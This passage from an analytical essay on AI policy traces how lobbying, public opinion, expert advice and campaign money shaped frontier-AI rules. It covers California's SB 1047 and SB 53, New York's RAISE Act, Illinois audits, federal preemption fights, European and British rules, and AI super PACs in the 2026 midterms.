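The Pentagon and Anthropic can each hurt the other, but neither has got what it wanted. The Pentagon did not get Claude on its own terms, and Anthropic lost military business without changing how the military uses AI, because a competitor took the work. Google's employees also failed to change the military's use of AI when they opposed Project Maven, because that work went to other companies.

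### A request about cryptography

In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (December 2026) adds that the agency wanted any further work to be done by a small team coordinating with it. The companies had themselves told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

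The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December 2026) announced no pause. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. They may have agreed to more in private.

If the report is right, officials were trying to influence what companies investigate as well as what they release. The June order gives the NSA no power to do that. The agency has tried persuasion before. After a dispute with academic cryptographers in the late 1970s, it persuaded many of them to submit their papers for voluntary review before publication. The agreement did not cover their colleagues abroad, and the same objection applies now. Shafi Goldwasser, a founder of modern cryptography, argued in *In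 the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

### Why officials changed course

The timing points to Mythos. The administration spent 2025 removing rules, and it started drafting new ones within weeks of seeing a model that could break into computers better than nearly any human. The rules it wrote are about hacking and little else, as we would expect if a hacking model prompted them. This is also a small version of the fright that Aschenbrenner expected to move Washington. (His merger of the laboratories is nowhere in sight, and companies still choose what to train.)

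But officials knew what Mythos could do only because Anthropic told them and the public. If a company had used the same model internally without disclosing its capabilities, it might not have alarmed anyone. Anthropic says it worked closely with the government on the approach behind the June order, dealing with the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the security agencies.

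Fable 5's capabilities are a weaker explanation for its recall if older models really could do what alarmed the government. Officials may have misjudged a report they had only just received, or they may have had evidence they haven't shown. Conner raises hostility left over from the Pentagon dispute as another possible explanation. Officials gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI a polite request, which is suspicious. But OpenAI had seen what happened to Fable 5 and had shown officials its own model before launch, so they had less need to give an order.

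Lobbying by rivals explains the details of policy better than the change of direction. Musk and Zuckerberg tried to stop the order and got a 12-day delay. The review period also shrank from at least 90 days to at most 30, although nobody involved has said publicly that the calls were the reason. xAI had signed a testing agreement with CAISI only two weeks earlier, so Musk presumably objected to something more specific than testing. Amazon set off the recall, but it is also one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells Claude to its own cloud customers, so it lost money when the models went offline.

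The letters that experts signed in 2023 and 2025 had no visible effect on this administration, and being "something doomers wanted" counted against the order. Experts had more influence over the remedy, which was testing by government specialists before release. Britain and the United States set up such testing after Bletchley, and the Congressional Research Service finds that several tasks in Trump's order resemble ones in the Biden order he revoked. CAISI had survived under a new name, and it already had signed agreements and staff who knew how to test models. This fits Kingdon's observation that specialists keep a proposal ready until a problem comes up that it could solve.

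Public opinion is consistent with the new policy but does not explain its timing. In a 2026 Pew survey cited by the Center for AI Safety, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. But polls had already favoured safety over speed in 2025, when the administration was putting speed first, and the public still gave the issue very little priority when the administration changed course. None of the officials or lobbyists who described the May and June decisions to reporters mentioned polls. A president responding to voters would also have had strong reason to publish the framework before the November elections, but Trump did not. Public opinion may still have made the change easier, since Fortune noted that much of Trump's own movement favoured regulation.

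Most of this evidence comes from anonymous sources and from companies defending themselves. The minutes that would show why Commerce sent its letter may stay secret for decades, as most of the advice on the hydrogen bomb did.

### Who decides in China

China's controls are explicitly mandatory. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public in China a generative AI service that could sway public opinion, a category that covers nearly any chatbot. The Cyberspace Administration of China runs this system. It is both a state regulator and the office of a Communist Party commission chaired by Xi Jinping. Its tests largely check for politically forbidden content. The rules exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public, so training a model doesn't require a licence in China, just as it doesn't in America.

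The National Development and Reform Commission and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology steer investment. A party commission on science and technology, created in 2023, ranks above the ministries, and the Politburo sets the overall direction.

Experts reach these leaders mostly by invitation. In April 2025 Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, lectured at a Politburo study session on AI, where Xi called for systems to warn of AI risks and respond to emergencies. Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists, has signed warnings about catastrophic risk alongside Bengio, and Xi wrote to him in 2024 to praise his work. These contacts show that some experts have access to leaders, but they are weak evidence that the experts changed anyone's mind, because leaders choose whom to invite.

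The drafting of particular rules is better documented. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has traced several Chinese AI regulations back through academic papers, company reports and official drafts. In rules that took effect in January 2023, regulators called deepfake technology "deep synthesis", a name that researchers at the technology company Tencent had promoted because it sounded less sinister.

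## Legislative records: how AI laws passed, weakened or failed

American state legislatures publish drafts of their bills and often list who supports and opposes them, so we can see which clauses legislators cut before a bill became law and make a good guess at who wanted the cuts. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI since 2025, while Congress has passed none.

### California's first attempt

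In 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, which, as amended, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write and follow safety plans, hire outside auditors every year and be able to shut their models down.

Interest groups in California can formally sponsor a bill, which usually means they help write it and lobby for it. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an account from the bill's supporters, credits three sponsors with many of the bill's details. They were the Center for AI Safety, which knew the technical side; Encode Justice, a youth group founded by teenagers; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit that added a plan for a public computing cluster. These groups, an activist minority, therefore shaped the bill before most Californians could have had an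 opinion on it.

Companies then got much of SB 1047 changed. An early version would have created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, to review developers' yearly certifications, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that Wiener removed the division because stakeholders worried about excessive overhead. TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reported that the bill was also changed to require "reasonable care" from developers instead of "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe.

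Under the biggest change, the state's attorney general could no longer sue a developer for careless safety practices until critical harm was imminent or had already happened. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* attributes this change to a request from Anthropic. In a letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote that the amended bill could meaningfully improve the prevention of serious risks, though the company still had concerns.

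The public seems to have preferred the stricter version. In the AI Policy Institute's *Californians Support Strong Version of SB1047, Disagree With Anthropic's Proposed Changes*, at least 80% of voters supported each main element of the bill, including liability for catastrophic harm. The institute favours regulation, and few voters had probably thought much about when an attorney general should be able to sue. Still, Anthropic and most voters polled disagreed about specific clauses, and Anthropic got most of what it wanted.

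### Four polls on one bill

Polls on the bill as a whole gave very different results, which The American Prospect traced to their wording. The California Chamber of Commerce told people that the bill would make "small startup companies" risk fines of tens of millions of dollars and might drive jobs out of the state, and 46% then opposed it while 28% supported it. The AI Policy Institute told people that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if they caused a catastrophe without taking precautions, and 70% supported it. A poll for the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm found 77% support.

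The Chamber's question was the more misleading of the two that The American Prospect printed, because few small startups spend $100 million training a model. The best evidence comes from a poll whose wording, according to Astral Codex Ten, people on both sides had agreed on. In that poll, Californians supported the bill by 62% to 25%.

### One signature

The bill passed the Assembly 49–15 and the Senate 29–9, so its opponents' best hope was a veto from Governor Gavin Newsom. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that every major AI company either was lobbying against it or belonged to a trade group that was, though companies do not always share their trade group's view. Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill.

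The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz hired a friend of Newsom's as a lobbyist. Y Combinator, which funds startups, hired its first lobbyist in California, who also had close ties to the governor. Eight Californian Democrats in Congress asked Newsom to veto the bill, and Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, publicly opposed it. The American Prospect calculated that three of the eight had received $4.2 million over their careers from AI companies, AI investors and software companies in trade groups that opposed the bill, including donations from employees. But all three represented parts of Silicon Valley and might have opposed the bill without the money.

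Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost, without considering whether they were being used for something risky. He wrote that smaller models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give people "a false sense of security". He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

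Astral Codex Ten thinks that nobody sincerely holds the view that the bill should have covered small models, and suspects that Newsom was repaying favours. One likely creditor was the investor Ron Conway, who had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. This is a guess about motives. The claim that nobody held Newsom's view is also a little too strong, because three business groups made a similar argument against California's next bill and wrote that they had said the same about SB 1047. (It is a convenient argument for anyone who wants to delay a law, of course.)

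SB 1047 had large majorities in both houses, and probably among voters, but one official, Governor Newsom, stopped it with a veto. Whether or not they persuaded him, the people who lobbied him for the veto did not have the votes to defeat the bill in either house.

### What SB 53 lost

After the veto, Newsom appointed a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed their report and mainly required transparency. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. An analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists what legislators then cut or softened "to address opposition concerns".

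| Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|
| Outside audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Fines of up to $10 million | Fines of up to $1 million |
| "Large developer" means revenue above $100 million | Revenue above $500 million |
| Protection for whistleblowing employees and contractors | Employees only |
| Developers publish risk assessments of models they use in-house | Developers send confidential summaries to the state |

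The same document lists more than 50 organisations in favour of the bill, including Anthropic, the AI Futures Project, parents' groups and several unions. It lists nine that opposed the bill or demanded amendments, nearly all of them business associations. The nine still got the audits removed, although the governor's own experts had stressed independent evaluation. Most of the cuts concerned details that few voters would hear about, and Culpepper would expect business to do well on such details.

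Newsom's veto of SB 1047 probably helped opponents of SB 53, because legislators knew he could veto it too. He signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto.

The final law places little burden on most developers. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* notes that it mostly requires companies to publish safety policies they were already sharing, if inconsistently. Senator Scott Wiener's office described the bill as turning voluntary commitments into law. This is still useful because, as Anthropic argued in its letter of support, competition might otherwise tempt companies to weaken their safety programmes.

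### New York copies California, and Illinois adds audits

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, wrote it. Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with something almost identical to SB 53, according to sources cited in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025).

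Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) reports that tech lobbyists had asked for a law closer to California's, arguing that companies needed uniform rules. So California's text, which business groups had already weakened, became the starting point in New York. The New York Law Journal (2025) also attributes Hochul's changes to pressure from technology companies.

City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that legislators won back some provisions of New York's frontier AI bill. Developers must report a serious incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and a new state office will oversee them. But legislators lost the clause that would have stopped a company from releasing an unsafe model. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that Hochul signed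 the bill in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

| | Bans release of unsafe models | Time to report a serious incident | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | Yes | 72 hours | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, 30% for repeat offences |
| SB 53 | No | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million |
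| RAISE, as first passed | Yes | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million |
| RAISE, as amended | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois | No | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million |

Illinois then restored the independent audit requirement that California had dropped. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, is the first state law to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in 2028 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5 (NBC News, cited by anintent.pages.dev).

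Particle News' *Illinois Passes Bill Requiring Annual Third-Party Audits of Frontier AI* reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, while trade groups criticised it. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 two years earlier. Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, gives the company's reasons in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He wants states to pass matching laws that Congress can then turn into a single national standard, a strategy he calls "reverse federalism", and he warns states against adding much beyond the shared core.

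Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warns that under OpenAI's plan Congress could override the state laws immediately, but officials would need years to develop the tests and train the auditors that the federal system depends on. In the meantime, developers would face neither the state laws nor a working federal system. She also notes that OpenAI's proposal, unlike Anthropic's, would not let the government's testers block a release.

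### The vote of 99 to 1

The Nation (2024) reported that trade groups opposed to SB 1047 argued that Washington was already dealing with AI safety. In 2025 much of the industry supported preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on the same subject, with no federal safety law to replace them. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft reportedly pressed for it, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei publicly opposed it.

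In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation as part of a tax and spending bill. Senate rules allow such a bill to pass with a simple majority, but only if its clauses are mainly about money. The Senate Commerce Committee therefore made the freeze a condition for receiving broadband grants, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the freeze. An unusually broad coalition had opposed it, including governors and attorneys general from both parties, AI safety groups, unions, child-safety campaigners, musicians and populist conservatives such as Steve Bannon. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had agreed to a five-year compromise with Senator Ted Cruz, the freeze's main supporter. She abandoned the compromise when critics told her that its exemptions would not protect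 children or artists.

Senators disliked the freeze less than the margin suggests, since even Cruz voted to remove it once he had lost. The result might have been close if Blackburn had kept to the compromise. Voters' general opposition to the freeze probably mattered less than the number of organised groups, including ones that Republican senators usually listen to, that each had a law they wanted to keep. AI safety groups would probably have lost alone, but they won after the fight spread to people who cared about country music and children's phones. This fits Schattschneider's account of how the weaker side can win by widening a conflict.

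Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn but failed to get it into the annual defence bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

### Federal bills in December 2026

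In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined federal safety rules with preemption that could have displaced all three state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), the lawyer Charlie Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought the preemption made it worse than nothing. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, also objected to the preemption, ArcaMax reported.

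The critics had some effect. In July, Obernolte and Trahan, joined by two more members from each party, introduced part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). The bill would override far less state law than the draft. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, it would take precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, but would generally leave states free to regulate how people use AI.

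By December, preemption had disappeared from the leading proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | Who tests models | Main requirement | Sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government staff inside the companies | Models must meet federal safety standards before the company uses or releases them | Two Democrats and a Republican |
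| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release | A Democrat |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards | A Democrat; Obernolte is still in talks |

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its sponsors had outlined it in November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Officials could limit how fast a company's models improve or how much the company puts into developing them, which would give the government power over training as well as releases. Most of the act would not take effect for 18 months.

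Obernolte's absence from the revised FRONTIER Act suggests that Republican support depended partly on preemption. Without preemption, the bills may be closer to what safety groups want but less likely to pass.

Congressional leaders can also stop a bill without opposing it, by never scheduling a vote. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were publicly pressing leaders for a vote on their bill (Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

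The executive branch has moved faster. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Fifteen months earlier, California's legislators had dropped a version of that requirement that would have given developers much more time.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before most people had heard of chatbots, and rules for general-purpose models had to be added later. In 2022 OpenAI privately lobbied officials not to treat such models as high-risk by default, but it soon publicly called for governments to license the most powerful ones, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

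The sharpest dispute came in November 2023, when France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for these models with codes of conduct. Cédric O, who had recently been France's minister for digital affairs, was an adviser to and shareholder in Mistral, a promising French developer. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI that senior Commission officials held in 2023, including 84 with companies and trade associations and 12 with civil society groups.

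The companies still failed to keep binding rules out of the final act, which requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce severe risks and to report serious incidents. The European Parliament had insisted on binding rules and could veto the act. But lobbying probably helped make the rules lighter, and much of their detail went into a code of practice that companies helped draft.

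Industry did better after the law passed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and that November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Those uses affect far more companies than frontier models do, so a much wider business coalition backed the request. The technical standards that companies needed were also late, which gave officials a reason to delay unrelated to lobbying.

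### Britain's missing bill

Britain's Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding regulation for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. It won a large majority but has not introduced a bill. Ministers reportedly delayed the legislation in 2025, partly to align with the Trump administration.

Public opinion does not explain the delay. In a January 2025 YouGov poll, 87% of Britons supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. The campaign group ControlAI paid for the poll, and the question mentioned no costs, but no plausible wording would have produced a majority against the law.

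ControlAI's staff have tried to win over members of parliament one at a time, briefing them in person about the risk of human extinction and helping constituents write to them. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had publicly supported binding rules for the most powerful AI. That is an impressive number for a small organisation, and it supports the finding from American experiments that legislators hear little about most issues. But the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable, so 100 sympathetic members can't introduce a law that ministers don't want, and few of them are likely to rebel over an issue that sways hardly any voters.

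### Counting lobbyists

About a quarter of federal lobbyists in the United States lobbied on AI at least once in 2025. *Generative Influence*, a study by Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) for the consumer group Public Citizen, counted 3,570 of them, up from 1,332 in 2022. When each lobbyist is counted once per client, 82% worked for companies or their trade groups, and the rest worked for clients such as unions, universities and campaigners.

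These figures include anyone whose filings mentioned AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres, so a hospital's lobbyist could count. Far fewer lobbyists work on frontier AI. Fortune (2026) reported that six companies (Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI) employed 307 lobbyists in early 2026. Many of them also worked on other subjects.

Spending on AI lobbying has also grown. Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*), and preemption was one of the main subjects (Bloomberg Government, *The AI Industry Boom*, 2026). In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent $5.99 million on federal lobbying, Google $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million, Anthropic nearly $2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million (Axios, *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights*, 2026).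 Anthropic's lobbyists met members of both chambers and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury. Meta spent about the same amount in the third quarter as in the second (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026).

Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that this lobbying has "effectively throttled" federal regulation. Their numbers fit that conclusion but can't prove it, because Congress fails to pass most bills on any subject. Companies also spent heavily on preemption in 2025 and lost the vote 99–1. The side with more lobbyists often fails to change the law, as Baumgartner and colleagues found for older issues, and for most of this period the companies' opponents were the ones who needed Congress to change it.

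### Who pays the campaigners

The safety groups depend on a few rich donors. Vitalik Buterin, who co-created Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. The Center for AI Safety has received millions from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. ControlAI's funders include Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic. Encode's funders include the Omidyar Network, the philanthropy of eBay's founder. PauseAI, which organises street protests calling for a halt to training the most powerful models, has much less money and relies heavily on volunteers.

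In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute, which paid the salaries of AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. Opponents of regulation argued that a billionaire was placing staff where they could write laws. Horizon said it does not tell its fellows what policies to support. Even if so, the programme could influence policy through the people it selects.

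The companies' side has placed people in higher positions, including David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and Sriram Krishnan, who came to the White House from Andreessen Horowitz. Sacks's critics said his policies could benefit companies he had invested in. He replied that he had sold his main AI holdings and followed the ethics rules.

Supporters and opponents of SB 1047 made similar accusations against each other. Opponents accused Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, of a conflict of interest because he owned part of an AI safety company. Astral Codex Ten reports that he then gave up equity worth about $20 million. Pelosi had cited an article against the bill by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, and supporters pointed out that Li had founded a billion-dollar startup with backing from Andreessen Horowitz. They also noted that Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator claimed to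 speak for "little tech" while owning stakes in OpenAI.

In 2025 OpenAI sent Encode a subpoena while the group was working on SB 53. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, called this intimidation. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing the company, was secretly funding its critics. Encode said Musk was not funding the group.

The safety groups have gained most from allies who don't share their main worry. Unions want to protect jobs, and parents' groups want to protect children from chatbots. Dean Ball, later a Trump adviser, warned after the SB 1047 veto that such alliances could turn AI safety into a general movement against technology. He wrote that some supporters of the bill did not believe in catastrophic risk at all. Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that the two camps had moved closer together, because the dangers of AI had become more concrete and safety campaigners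 had shown that they would oppose big technology companies.

Companies also take these allies seriously. In 2025 the American Innovators Network, which Andreessen Horowitz backs, spent more than $50,000 on over 90 online advertisements about Californian politics. More than two dozen of them attacked a bill to restrict children's use of companion chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*. Two trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, each reported spending about $200,000 on lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of that year (Tech Oversight's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*). In October, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed the chatbot bill and signed a milder one.

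## Elections, campaign money and local votes on data centres

Companies that lobby legislators can also try to influence who gets elected. On 3 November 2026 Americans elected the whole House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate, in the first midterm elections in which AI executives and investors spent heavily. On the same day, people in dozens of towns and counties voted directly on data centres.

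### Two networks of super PACs

A super PAC is an American campaign committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums, as long as it doesn't give to candidates or coordinate with them. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national AI standard that would override stricter state laws. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them.

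Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in the writer Molly White's tracker, counts $80.8 million in the network's official filings. By that count, three households gave about 93% of the money. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network had announced a total of more than $140 million by April. The larger figure may include money for an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to disclose its donors.

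The rival network, Public First, started a few months later and wants stronger safeguards. Its affiliated nonprofit said in June that it had raised $80 million, including $20 million from Anthropic (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The condition may matter less than it seems, because money for the nonprofit's other work can free up funds for elections. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. According to Citation Needed, some critics think Anthropic favours rules that would help its own business.

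Sataua reports from White's data that AI super PACs, including some smaller groups, spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Semblen's *The 2026 midterms, analyzed* (2026) puts all outside spending on congressional races at $3.69 billion, so AI groups accounted for about 2% of it.

### The Manhattan primary

In November 2025, Leading the Future chose its first target, Alex Bores, the state assembly member who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Bores was running in the Democratic primary for the 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Democrats almost always win this seat, so the primary effectively decides who gets it. Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, pointed out that Bores was far from leading the race at the time.

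Keeping one new member out of the 435-member House would hardly change AI policy. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White argues that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. Leading the Future copied this method from Fairshake, a super PAC network that is funded by the cryptocurrency industry and spent $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024.

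Bores lost on 23 June 2026. Micah Lasher, another assembly member, won with 39% of the vote to Bores's 35%, according to Ainauten's *The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores*. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* reports that Lasher was the retiring congressman's preferred successor and campaigned on housing, affordability and his long history in Democratic politics. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent $10 million to support him.

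Leading the Future gained very little from this result, because Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act. Politico's *Silicon Valley's anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports that he also supports a moratorium on building data centres, which Bores did not support. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* that in his victory speech Lasher told the AI companies on both sides, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

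News reports give very different totals for the race.

| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Who paid for the support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, June | Over $18 million | $8 million | All the super PACs that favour tough AI rules; about $12 million came from Public First |
| Rogelberg, June | $19 million | $8 million | All the super PACs that favour AI safety |
| Sledge, October | About $13 million | About $8 million | Public First only |
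| Sataua, November | About $15 million | $8.1 million | Public First only |

Sledge gives only a combined total of $21.3 million for the two networks, so the table's split assumes that about $8 million of it was spent against Bores. The sources agree on how much Leading the Future spent. They differ on the other side's total, mostly because some count only Public First and others add smaller groups on the same side. That doesn't explain why the figures for Public First alone range from $12 million to $15 million, though later filings may have added some spending. Sataua also gives a total of more than $40 million in outside money, which presumably includes Bloomberg's spending on Lasher.

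Bores's supporters think the attacks helped him. Encode's Nathan Calvin told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). This is plausible, but $19 million of advertising in his favour would have raised almost any candidate's poll numbers. The support may also have lost Bores some votes. In a debate described by Fortune (2026), Lasher suggested that Bores would be beholden to the technology companies behind his campaign.

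Brad Carson, who helps lead Public First, called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it showed how much money supporters of AI safety could raise. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, dismissed this as spin. Josh Vlasto, co-founder of Leading the Future, said only that the group would keep supporting candidates who wanted a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". A person familiar with the group's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way.

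There is no obvious sign that the attack on Bores deterred members of Congress from proposing strict AI laws, as they had put forward three strict bills by December. In Utah, the White House had pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican, to drop an AI transparency bill. He criticised AI super PACs during his campaign and won his state Senate race in the same week that Bores lost. Still, some politicians may have been deterred, because a legislator who decides not to write a bill leaves no record.

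### Safe seats and contested seats

Both networks mostly backed winning candidates in the primaries. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won, one had lost and two had not yet faced voters, according to a CNBC analysis republished by Rep. Lieu's office. Public First had supported candidates in 11 races, and only Bores lost.

AI super PACs' win records are weak evidence of influence, because the groups mostly support incumbents, who usually win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found, for example, that Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

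The two AI networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries and much less afterwards. A few days before the general election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

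The table shows how the two networks did in seven contested seats. The figures come from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Some of the money went to the candidates' primaries.

| Race | Network and its position | Spending | Did its side win? |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future, for Darline Graham (Republican) | $4.8 million | No |
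| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future, for Aaron Flint (Republican) | $0.6 million | No |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future, for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) | $0.5 million | No |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future, for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | $0.3 million | Yes |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First, for Scott Singer (Republican) | $0.9 million | No |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First, for Rhett Marques (Republican) | $1.0 million | No |
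| Colorado, 8th District | Public First, against Gabe Evans (Republican) | $0.6 million | Yes |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | $0.3 million | Yes |

A third group, the conservative Alliance for a Better Future, supported Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, and all four lost.

### A Democratic wave

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats won control of Congress. Their victory makes it very hard to tell what AI spending achieved. Republicans lost ten of the eleven contested races above, whichever AI group had helped or attacked them. The exception was Ricketts, and the cryptocurrency industry had spent $13.5 million against his opponent. The candidates' parties were a better predictor of these results than which AI network supported them.

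Graham's defeat in South Carolina looks most like an effect of AI. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points in a state that usually elects Republicans. But Democrats also won Republican-held Senate seats in Iowa and Kansas, where AI groups had spent less than $200,000 each, so Andrews might have won anyway.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", although most of the Republicans it backed in close races also lost. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

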